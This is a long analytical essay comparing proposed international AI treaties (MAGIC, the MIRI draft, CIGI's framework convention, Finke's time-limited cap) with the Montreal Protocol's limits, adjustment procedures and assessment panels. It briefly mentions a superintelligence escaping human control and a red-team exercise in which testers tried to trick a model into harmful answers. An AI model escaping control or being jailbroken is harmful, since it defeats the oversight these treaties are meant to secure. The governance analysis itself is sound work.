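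The proposal's history of the chemicals also leaves out the use of HCFCs as a stopgap and the warming that HFCs cause. The substitutes were "safer" only for the ozone layer, which was the problem people had set out to solve. This matters because the plan would leave everything below 10²⁴ FLOP to national rules. The authors acknowledge that people could misuse smaller models, but they set that risk aside because they think human oversight can largely contain it. The full history would also have given them a useful argument, since the parties later brought the substitutes under the same treaty.

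MAGIC's central feature, a monopoly on dangerous work at one secret site, has no counterpart in the ozone treaty. The 1987 limits applied to each country's total and left governments to decide which factories would make what remained. The proposal's model for the secret site is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

### Citing the treaty to show that a halt is possible

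The campaign group PauseAI wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists the Montreal Protocol first among global agreements against new technologies, ahead of the bans on biological and chemical weapons. It cites the treaty only for its results, crediting it with ending CFC production in 197 countries and cutting emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99 per cent.

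PauseAI argues that AI may even be easier to restrain than earlier technologies, because a pause on new models takes away nothing that people already use. This is a fair point about consumers, who did have to give up their old spray cans, but PauseAI's further claim that few companies would lobby against a pause is harder to accept.

PauseAI also suggests that the United States, or even California, could halt the most advanced work on its own, since China is "pretty far behind". MIRI's researchers disagree. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years. If these estimates are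 right, the case for a treaty is much the same as it was for CFCs, where producers in one country gained whenever those in another held back.

Aaron Scher, the first name on that draft, had presented an early version of it in August 2025 as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). The talk lists the Montreal Protocol alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons agreements to answer people who think that limits on AI are too strange to consider. Scher tells the audience to conclude only that governments have done similar things before, not that such limits are normal or that anyone knows how to make them work.

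The treaty supports that much. Scher then lists ways in which AI differs from the precedents:

- Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies develop AI.
- In AI, the more useful system is also the more dangerous one.
- People do not yet agree that AI is dangerous.
- The expected gains are much larger, as is the industry.
- A superintelligence that escaped control would kill its makers too, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage.

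The ozone treaty resembles the AI case more closely than the nuclear agreements do on two of these points, though Scher does not say so. Private companies made CFCs, and the countries that produced them lost ozone along with everyone else. The second similarity is limited, because each producer bore only a small part of a slow, shared loss and kept the profit from its own sales, so it could still gain by continuing production. Scher thinks a government that understood superintelligence would see no gain in building it. Much of the disagreement over any halt is about whether governments will come to share that view.

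### What the MIRI draft would limit

MIRI published the full draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary and a note on precedent for most of them. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join later. It sets three limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would prohibit training altogether.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need permission. It would hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
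- Above 10²³ FLOP, governments would prohibit further training of a model that already exists.

Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Existing models would have a separate limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models. Governments could not take those weights back, but they could still stop people from substantially upgrading the models.

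A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have been well below current practice from the first day. The draft gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. In the talk, Scher compared this to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake before you can see the edge.

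To police the limits, governments would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspection. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, working at a realistic rate, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could do little harm. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so the drafters want continuous checks at large sites rather than occasional visits.

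The agreement's technical body could exempt larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving cars or safety tests, and companies could keep running their existing models.

The limits on research go much further than anything in the ozone treaty. Governments would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips and how to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

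Scher and colleagues call restrictions on AI research "normally a bad idea" but defend them as unavoidable. A model's ability depends on both how much computation is used and how good the methods are, so if governments limited only computation, better methods would continue to drive progress. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a legal precedent. Under that act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, though American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The ozone agreements, by contrast, encouraged research, and work on substitutes helped industry give up CFCs.

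Governments would also find it hard to verify a research ban, and Scher told the audience that this was one of the weakest parts of the plan. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and be stationed at some companies. This might be manageable while the research depends on a small number of people, and the draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. If AI systems did the research, Scher said, inspectors would have to find out what those systems were working on, which would be much harder.

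The draft's allowance for existing models is also out of date. In 2025 its drafters thought that year's models were safe enough to keep running. Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that by April 2026 Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Scher had allowed for this and said that, once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The 2025 limits would let a model like Mythos keep running.

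### Arms control supplies the precedents

MIRI mentions the Montreal Protocol once in its notes on precedent, in passing. The note concerns the article on moving chips into monitored facilities, which would require governments to impose rules on private companies. The drafters give two American examples of a government doing so: Congress's amendment of the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the US ratified the Protocol, and the law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect.

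For the limits on training they looked to weapons treaties:

- In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.
- The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of them.
- The START treaty of 1991 required each side to give up more than 4,000 warheads.

The last two support setting a limit below what states already have. The 1987 ozone schedule set such limits on a commercial product, with a percentage and a date for each step, so it was arguably the more relevant example for a cap on companies, but the drafters did not use it there. MIRI's shorter summary leaves the ozone treaty out of its list of main precedents. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, again cites test-ban, naval and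 nuclear arms treaties for its training limits.

The hardest part of the agreement is convincing the United States that China is not cheating, and vice versa. The ozone treaty offers little help because it relies on governments to report their own figures. The draft therefore copies inspections, satellite surveillance and short-notice visits from arms control, which has decades of experience with them.

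Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, has used the ozone example even less since. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti published later in 2023, cites MAGIC but draws its principles only from weapons treaties and another draft treaty on AI. In the 2026 article, written as head of ControlAI, Miotti argues for a ban on superintelligence using only the nuclear example. Six months earlier, ControlAI's adviser Connor Leahy had opened with the ozone hole when speaking in the Canadian parliament. The campaign evidently regards the ozone treaty as one illustration among several and does not depend on it.

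The 2023 compute-cap treaty is in some ways stricter than MIRI's draft. Both set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 2023 treaty would ban possessing or using a model above the limit as well as training one, so GPT-4 would have become illegal. National regulation would apply from 10²¹ FLOP, and member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second country ratified it. Unlike the ozone treaty, it doesn't require the ratifying countries to account for a minimum share of world consumption, so two small countries could bring it into force without restraining any leading developer.

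### The 1987 schedule applied to a training run

None of these proposals uses the ozone treaty's method, a schedule of cuts from a baseline. The following calculation illustrates what that would mean, but nobody has proposed it.

The original Montreal Protocol schedule called for a freeze on CFCs in 1989, followed by cuts to 80 per cent of the frozen level in 1993 and 50 per cent in 1998. If the largest training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and governments applied the same schedule to it, the limit would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and fall to 8 × 10²⁵ after four years and 5 × 10²⁵ after nine. The MIRI draft sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one-fiftieth of that final limit and would cut the largest run by 99 per cent in one step.

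The halving would also achieve much less than it did for CFCs, because a given amount of computation does not stay equally powerful. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year, a figure on which Scher and colleagues rely. If that continued, a run of *C* FLOP made *t* years from now would be worth *C* × 3ᵗ FLOP with today's methods:

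| Years after the freeze | Limit under the 1987 schedule | Worth, with the methods of year 0 | Worth of a fixed 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 9 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 × 10²⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |

By the time the limit had fallen by half, developers could legally train a model equivalent to one trained with nearly 10,000 times the compute of the original run. Even if governments imposed the 50 per cent cut on the first day, better methods would cancel it out in under eight months. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would last longer, but after just over four years it would allow a model as capable as the one that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

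A cap in FLOP is like a limit on tonnes of a gas that becomes three times as destructive every year. A tonne of CFC-11, by contrast, destroys the same amount of ozone whichever year it is made, so the Montreal Protocol could give each chemical a fixed ozone-depleting potential and count tonnes.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap, as MAGIC and the 2023 treaty propose. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it by two thirds every year. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would fall to about 5 × 10¹⁹ after nine years, which a single H100 could perform in about 14 hours. Inspectors would by then have to monitor individual chips, and soon afterwards home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research as well. Even an imperfect research ban would help. If it slowed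 the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the fixed cap of 10²⁴ would take about 11 years to reach the same point.

The threefold figure is an average from past language models, and progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, according to the same estimate. A limit on training also does not stop models from improving by using more computation on each answer, a technique that has become common since late 2024.

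The illustration also makes the 1987 schedule look better suited to AI than it is. The ozone treaty limited each country's total annual production, not the size of any single batch. A faithful copy would limit a country's total training computation, so a government could meet a 50 per cent cut by allowing half as many runs, each as large as before. This would save a lot of electricity without making the most capable model any less capable.

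### Phase-downs or bans

All three detailed proposals are bans. Each would take effect at full strength, and none contains a dated series of cuts.

| Proposal | What it would ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | What could end or loosen the ban |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Training anywhere outside one laboratory | No condition for ending it; the laboratory could expand its own models once it had proved them safe |
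| The 2023 compute-cap treaty | Developing, possessing or using a model | Compelling evidence that an international agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely |
| The MIRI draft | New training, with some exceptions | Years of success in making AI do what people intend, plus controls on misuse |

The falling limits in MAGIC and the 2023 treaty are meant to keep the most capable legal model about as capable as before while methods improve, so they are not a phase-down, although they can look like one. The MIRI draft has stages for the politics and the inspections, but its training limits would not come in gradually. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Once the agreement was in force, inspectors would register the largest data centres on the first day and the smallest clusters over two years.

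These writers call for a ban because of how they think the harm would happen. Ozone loss grew with the total amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, so each tonne of production avoided did some good, and a small country that cheated did limited damage. It was therefore reasonable to begin by halving CFCs and then see what industry could manage next. MIRI expects the catastrophe to come from a single system, built once, by anyone. If that is right, training half as many giant models would reduce the risk by an unknown amount, possibly zero.

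The same belief explains why MIRI proposes much harsher enforcement than that of the ozone parties, who have never gone beyond restricting trade. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a data centre in another country, including one that never joined. A country leaving the agreement would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

People who do not expect a single sudden catastrophe have less reason to accept any of this. They may worry more about harms that grow with the use of AI, such as lost jobs or fraud. A gradual limit on AI use makes sense in principle for those harms, but all three proposals would mainly restrict how developers train AI.

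The limits also change in opposite directions under the two approaches. The ozone parties began with a mild limit, tightened it as substitutes improved, and intend most of the resulting bans to be permanent. MIRI would begin with the strictest limit and relax it once researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, which it thinks could take decades. Under its plan, governments would have to accept nearly the whole burden at the start, before they had any experience of working together under the agreement. They did not have to do that in 1987, and they probably would not have signed if they had.

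## Calls for a general treaty first and detailed limits later

The 1987 limits on CFCs followed the general commitments of the Vienna Convention in 1985. Some writers see this order as the useful lesson for AI. Governments that can't yet agree on what to restrict can still agree on aims, hold regular meetings and pay for research. They can then add binding rules one subject at a time and adjust the limits as they learn more.

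The idea appeals to people who want a treaty but doubt that anyone could write a good one today. Developers cannot tell before training how dangerous a model will be, so any figure that governments put in a treaty now is partly a guess. A framework convention lets governments join without giving up much at first and set the figures later.

The ozone agreements came in two stages as much to get around a deadlock as to wait for better science. The Toronto Group of countries already wanted cuts before 1985, and governments settled for the Vienna Convention partly because the group and the European Community failed to agree on limits. The convention entered into force only in September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol.

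### The CIGI proposal

The fullest plan of this kind for AI is the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed in 2024 by Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and two colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. States would begin with a general treaty that has one broad aim, which is to make AI beneficial, safe and inclusive. The treaty would set out principles, such as preparing for the worst case, and create a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all member states. Governments would leave most other institutions for later so that they could reach agreement quickly.

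Protocols would do the rest. CIGI lists nine possible ones, in three groups:

- **Benefits:** access to AI tools and skills, the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and the sharing of the income AI generates.
- **Risks:** public safety, concentration of power, manipulation by very persuasive AI, and military use.
- **Decisions:** a legitimate way to make choices about AI that affect everyone, and a worldwide discussion about human-level and possibly sentient AI.

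States could negotiate and sign each protocol separately, so a dispute over taxing AI profits would not hold up an agreement on safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with safety because they think AI could cause catastrophic harm within a few years, and that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding it.

Their safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

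| Risk | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international rules, though countries could make their own |
| Manageable | A licence under common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection of the model's weights from theft |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in one joint international laboratory, so that competitors do not cut corners to beat each other |
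| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until safety methods bring the risk down |

Five bodies would run the system. A council of governments would set the boundaries between tiers, a scientific commission would estimate which tier each kind of AI belongs in, and an agency would set standards and check compliance. The other two would be the laboratory and an adjudicator for disputes.

Under this arrangement, governments would make the political decision of how much risk to accept, as nuclear regulators do when they require a reactor's yearly chance of severe core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000. Scientists would then estimate the risk of a particular system. Where the scientists disagreed, governments would give most weight to the more pessimistic estimates. Experts disagree so widely about the risk of catastrophe that this rule alone could move many advanced models into a stricter tier.

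The tiers also make the plan flexible, because systems could move between them without a new treaty. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, the joint laboratory would have little to do. If AI advanced quickly and safety research lagged, the most advanced work would move to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would hold back from the most powerful models.

CIGI's plan has the same structure as the ozone treaties, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues never cite those treaties or call for a Montreal Protocol for AI. Their examples of framework conventions are the UN treaties on climate change and organised crime. The plan resembles the ozone treaties because the climate negotiators had followed the ozone pattern.

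The climate treaty is a less encouraging example. Governments adopted it in 1992 and agreed on binding emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005 without the United States. The two treaties had much the same design but very different results, so the design cannot be the main reason the ozone treaty succeeded.

CIGI wants governments to adopt the convention and the safety protocol as soon as possible, without waiting for the research to be finished. It would let a core group of states start the protocol before the others joined.

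### Arguments over framework conventions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. Its case for framework conventions comes mostly from the legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who fear that separate treaties on separate AI problems would leave AI law fragmented. Maas had co-written the 2020 paper that attributed the spread of HFCs to poor coordination between treaties. A single convention could cover safety, research, technical standards and the sharing of benefits, with precise terms where governments agree and the science is clear, and vaguer terms elsewhere.

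A convention may be so broad that it commits nobody to anything. To reduce this risk, Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. They would also put the verification methods, and an institution to carry them out, into the convention itself. CIGI's plan lists the protocols but sets no deadlines, and it provides for inspectors in the safety protocol rather than in the convention.

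The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights is already a framework convention, and it was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. But as Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out, each country can decide how to apply it to the private sector, which builds most of the advanced models.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal is a treaty that, unlike a framework convention, would from the start require audits of every model above a compute threshold. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause its development. States would therefore accept their duties when they signed and leave only the threshold open, which is closer to the Montreal Protocol's adjustments than to the Vienna Convention.

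The compute threshold is unsettled. The proposals covered in the review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers cited in the review, think regulators may need to revise a threshold every couple of months.

Other researchers in the review consider any treaty unrealistic for now, because the great powers are rivals and treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. They would build on existing bodies and voluntary commitments instead. Palacio proposes a middle course in which governments make commitments and strengthen them over time, as they do under the Paris Agreement, but with independent testing and verification modeled on nuclear oversight. Political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments. The Paris Agreement has no such penalties, and a framework that added them would lose some of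 the wide membership that makes Paris attractive.

### Finke's reversal of the two stages

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, adapts the two-stage approach of the Vienna Convention. In 1985, governments committed themselves to research and left the limits for later. Under Finke's plan, they would instead limit training computation at once and decide later when to raise the limit.

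Finke reverses the order mainly because AI development is fast and exponential, while ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. Governments therefore can't leave AI development without limits during a research stage. The reversal might also produce better rules for ending the limits, because after a few years governments would have seen how the limits affected safety research.

Most proposals for a halt include little about how it would end. Finke looked for guidance in nine earlier treaties, on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate and ozone. None defined success in a way that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

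Finke then compared seven ways to loosen or end a limit on AI. The most important test was how accurately the condition for doing so reflected the real danger. Next came how much sovereignty the condition left to governments, and then how easily everyone could verify that it had been met, while precedent counted least.

| Way to loosen or end the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
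| No condition | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| A period without AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated |

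Progress in safety is closest to what governments would want to know, but it is hard to turn into a rule. A treaty might, for example, require an AI system that testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. Finke cites a 2025 experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

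People would also try to manipulate the conditions. Companies could aim to pass the test without removing the danger, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an AI incident on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a timetable and leaves the conditions open:

- The limit would apply from the start, and the agreement would end after five years.
- During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society.
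- The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The organisation would make proposals but not final decisions, because some governments fear AI more than others and might find a body with the final say too lax or too strict. If unanimous agreement looked unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of states whose consent would be enough.

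A fixed term is easy to verify and gives governments time to work out better conditions. It also has good precedents. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a term of 15 years and its 2010 successor a term of ten, both with the option of a five-year extension. Finke's term of five years, with a two-year extension, is much shorter, and the paper gives no particular reason for either length.

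Finke bases the four months' notice for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free to respond before it was finished, and a longer notice period might leave them bound while the outsider caught up. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. The ozone treaties require a year, and no party has ever left them.

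Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Such clauses have caused trouble before. Many states, for example, still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Rules for changing the limits

Finke's paper is about raising the limit, but governments would probably have to lower it as well. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues use, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 243 times (3⁵) the original limit after five years, and nearly 2,200 times after the two-year extension. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap but sets out no procedure for lowering it.

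The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its limits through a procedure called adjustment, but because of the required notice periods, a change takes at least about a year. By then, a cap on AI would allow models worth three times as much.

MIRI's draft treaty would allow much faster changes. If waiting posed a security risk, the director of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The technical body could also test models that developers had trained legally, to help judge whether the limits were still right.

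The draft has two versions, which give control of the council to different countries. One is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues.

| | Ozone adjustment | MIRI draft, book website | MIRI draft, November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest effect | About a year after the proposal | Immediately, for 30 days | Immediately, for 30 days |
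| Who decides on a lasting change | All parties, by consensus if possible, otherwise by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and other countries | A council of 15, by consensus within 24 hours, otherwise by majority vote | A council that starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto |
| Changes to the treaty itself | Bind only the states that ratify them | Need the acceptance of every party | Need only the agreement of the council |

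In the version on the book's website, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council, and the parties would elect the other ten. No member would have a veto over the limits. The council could meet with ten members present, so six votes might be enough, and the United States and China could both be outvoted. Neither country seems likely to accept that.

The November version solves this problem but lets either power end an emergency limit after a month by withholding its approval. A power would be most tempted to do so when its own companies had found the new method that made the limit necessary.

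The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never had to choose between these dangers, because they have made every adjustment by consensus. They could wait for consensus because a few more months of CFC production did limited damage.

Scher and colleagues' main precedent for separating technical changes from amendments is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes technical changes easier to approve. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would have been at least as good a precedent, since it applies to numerical limits on private industry and governments have used it many times.

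### The objection from speed

The usual objection to copying the ozone sequence is that AI is advancing faster than the ozone layer was being lost. More than four years passed between the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the first limit on CFCs in July 1989. By the threefold estimate, a given amount of computation would become more than 100 times as useful for training AI during the same delay.

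Delay could also make the limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread more widely the longer governments wait, and they worry that states will build secret facilities once they understand what is at stake. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. The ozone negotiators didn't face this problem, because CFC plants did not become harder to find during the negotiations.

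Finke's reversal answers the objection for the period after governments sign, because the limits would already be in place while the research went on. It would not shorten the talks beforehand and could easily make them longer. Even the Vienna Convention took governments four years to negotiate. Under Finke's plan, governments would have to agree on the size of the cap before they had any treaty, and developers could train whatever they liked in the meantime.

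Safety depends on how soon the first limit applies. A weak convention that governments sign next year, with a protocol two years later, would restrain AI sooner than a strong agreement that takes them five years to negotiate. This is the best argument for CIGI's approach, but it holds only if governments go on to agree on the protocol, and the climate talks show how long that can take.

The contrast between slow ozone loss and fast AI is also a little too simple. Atmospheric models had not predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, and governments agreed on a protocol with dated cuts a little over two years after its discovery. A serious AI accident might hurry negotiators in the same way, and they would move faster if they already had a convention and a schedule of meetings. But the ozone layer could recover from damage done during negotiations, and people who fear superintelligence do not expect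 a second chance. MIRI says on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that it would not recommend taking smaller steps first, because the danger might not become clearer before it is too late.

### Signing before the end is settled

Governments have accepted limits before without knowing how long they would last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But most of the countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under it had never had any. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be limiting an industry that they already lead and that they expect to bring large economic gains.

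Finke assumes that the governments signing would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fearful would probably accept a good deal of uncertainty about the outcome. But Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Company leaders may be less of an obstacle than expected. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, although they doubted an international agreement was feasible.

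Finke leaves the conditions for later but fixes the date, so each government would know when it signed that the cap would end after five years unless it agreed to something else. The MIRI draft is much more demanding because it has no end date. Scher and colleagues doubt that a five-year pause would be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

The fixed date makes Finke's agreement easier to sign but also easier to escape. A country that wanted to resume larger training runs could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Its companies could spend the last year building data centres for use once the cap lapsed. Finke recognises that developers might prepare this way and suggests that the limits might have to cover such preparation, which would make them harder to enforce.

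The ozone treaty's limits, by contrast, stay in force until the parties agree to change them. Finke's cap could also continue until the parties accepted conditions for raising it. A cautious government could then hold out for stricter conditions. An impatient one would have to withdraw, whereas if the cap expired, it could get what it wanted by failing to agree. Withdrawal could still free it within four months, and the United States or China would already have the data centres it needed. But it would have to announce that it was leaving and take the blame, and Finke expects reputation to be the main thing that keeps the great powers in the agreement.

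## Calls for an international scientific panel

A treaty whose limits can change needs someone to judge when to change them. Finke would create an organisation for this after the first limits took effect, and the ozone treaty has three assessment panels. Many people want an international panel of experts on AI, and the United Nations set one up in 2025. Very few of the people who want a panel have used the ozone panels as a model. They usually want a version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has summarised climate research for governments since 1988.

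### Who points to the ozone panels

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to proposing an AI version of the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel. It proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, a group of experts who would try to agree on what advanced AI can do, what it might do next and how to manage the dangers. It names the IPCC, a similar body for biodiversity and the ozone panel as possible models for the commission. But it mentions the ozone panel only in passing. The features it wants to copy, such as a shared vocabulary at the outset and a rule against prescribing policy, come from the other two.

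LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, also lists the ozone panel among the usual examples of bodies that build scientific consensus. But when the proposals for such a body name a model, they nearly always name the IPCC. The idea goes back at least to 2018, when France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, which later became the less ambitious Global Partnership on AI. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman made the same request in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. The IPCC is a common model outside AI too. Center for Global Development's *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* treats it as the role model for a new panel on drug-resistant infections.

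Harris and Schwab both admire the science behind the ozone treaty, and Schwab thinks the treaty worked because scientists gave governments "specific, measurable indicators to act on". But Harris asked for shared standards and Schwab for legal thresholds. No one seems to have called for an AI panel based on the ozone panels alone.

### How the ozone panels differ from the IPCC

Ozone assessments and IPCC reports differ most in what governments can do with them. Ozone assessments go to a meeting of the Montreal Protocol's parties, which can tighten limits that are already binding, while IPCC reports go to the UN climate talks, where each country now sets its own target.

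The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report both assess AI, but neither is linked to binding limits.

| | Ozone panels | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The parties appoint the co-chairs, who recruit most of the authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and an elected bureau selects | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair recruits the writers, and governments nominate advisers |
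| Industry experts | Yes, especially on the technology panel | A few | Yes, including four from big US technology companies | Mainly as reviewers |
| Who sets the questions | The parties, though the panels can raise new issues | Governments approve the outline | The General Assembly set the scope, and the panel chooses its topics | Governments set the broad subject, and the writers decide the contents |
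| How often reports appear | Every four years, with yearly technology reports | A full assessment every six or seven years | Every year, with briefs in between | About every year, with updates in between |
| Where the findings go | A meeting that can change binding limits | Climate talks, where countries set their own targets | A yearly dialogue with no power to make binding rules | International AI summits, which have no such power either |

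Governments have more control over the wording of an IPCC report. Ho and colleagues explain that government delegates go through the summary line by line with the scientists and can make only changes that fit the underlying research. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that climate politics has made this approval harder to get. The scientists who write the ozone assessment finalize their summary themselves. A government that dislikes it can still oppose new limits on chemicals at the next meeting, which may be one reason governments have not insisted on editing the text.

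Either timetable would be too slow for AI. If better methods keep tripling the usefulness of the same amount of computation each year, it would become 81 times as useful from one ozone assessment to the next, and at least 700 times as useful from one IPCC assessment to the next. The ozone panels partly avoid this problem because the technology panel reports every year and the parties can ask it for extra studies.

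Governments created the ozone panels after agreeing on the first cuts, but they created the IPCC four years before adopting the climate convention. People who want an AI panel now and limits later are therefore following the climate example, even if they admire the ozone one. To copy the ozone panels fully, governments would need a treaty for the panel to serve.

### How a panel finding became a phase-out

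The first ozone assessments show what that connection can do. In 1989, the year the treaty took effect, experts reviewed the science, environmental effects, technology and costs. Atmospheric chlorine was then about three parts per billion, and the scientists calculated that it would at least double, and might triple, over the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 treaty. The ozone hole had appeared when the level was nearer two parts per billion, so halving CFC use would not get rid of it.

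The scientists concluded that to do that, governments would probably have to end all emissions of the main CFCs, halons and two solvents that the treaty did not yet cover, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The technology experts judged that industry could cut its use of the five listed CFCs by about 95 per cent by 2000.

A working group of governments took up the combined findings in November 1989 and negotiated new controls. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005. The adjustment for the original CFCs and halons took effect in March 1991, about 16 months after the combined report, and the amendment for the solvents took effect in August 1992.

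The panels were not the only cause, since governments meeting in Helsinki in May 1989, before the panels had finished, had already declared that they would phase out CFCs by 2000. That declaration was not binding and set no date for the solvents. The panels gave negotiators a physical reason to include the solvents and some assurance that industry could manage the cuts. Parties still use the panels this way. At talks in July 2025, delegates relied on the technology panel's latest report in their discussions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

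An AI panel would need a measure like the chlorine figure, one that rises with the danger. Training computation is the closest candidate, but the same amount produces a more capable model every year. Schwab would use tests of what a model can do, but concedes that rapid progress makes the thresholds hard to set.

### What exists for AI at the end of 2026

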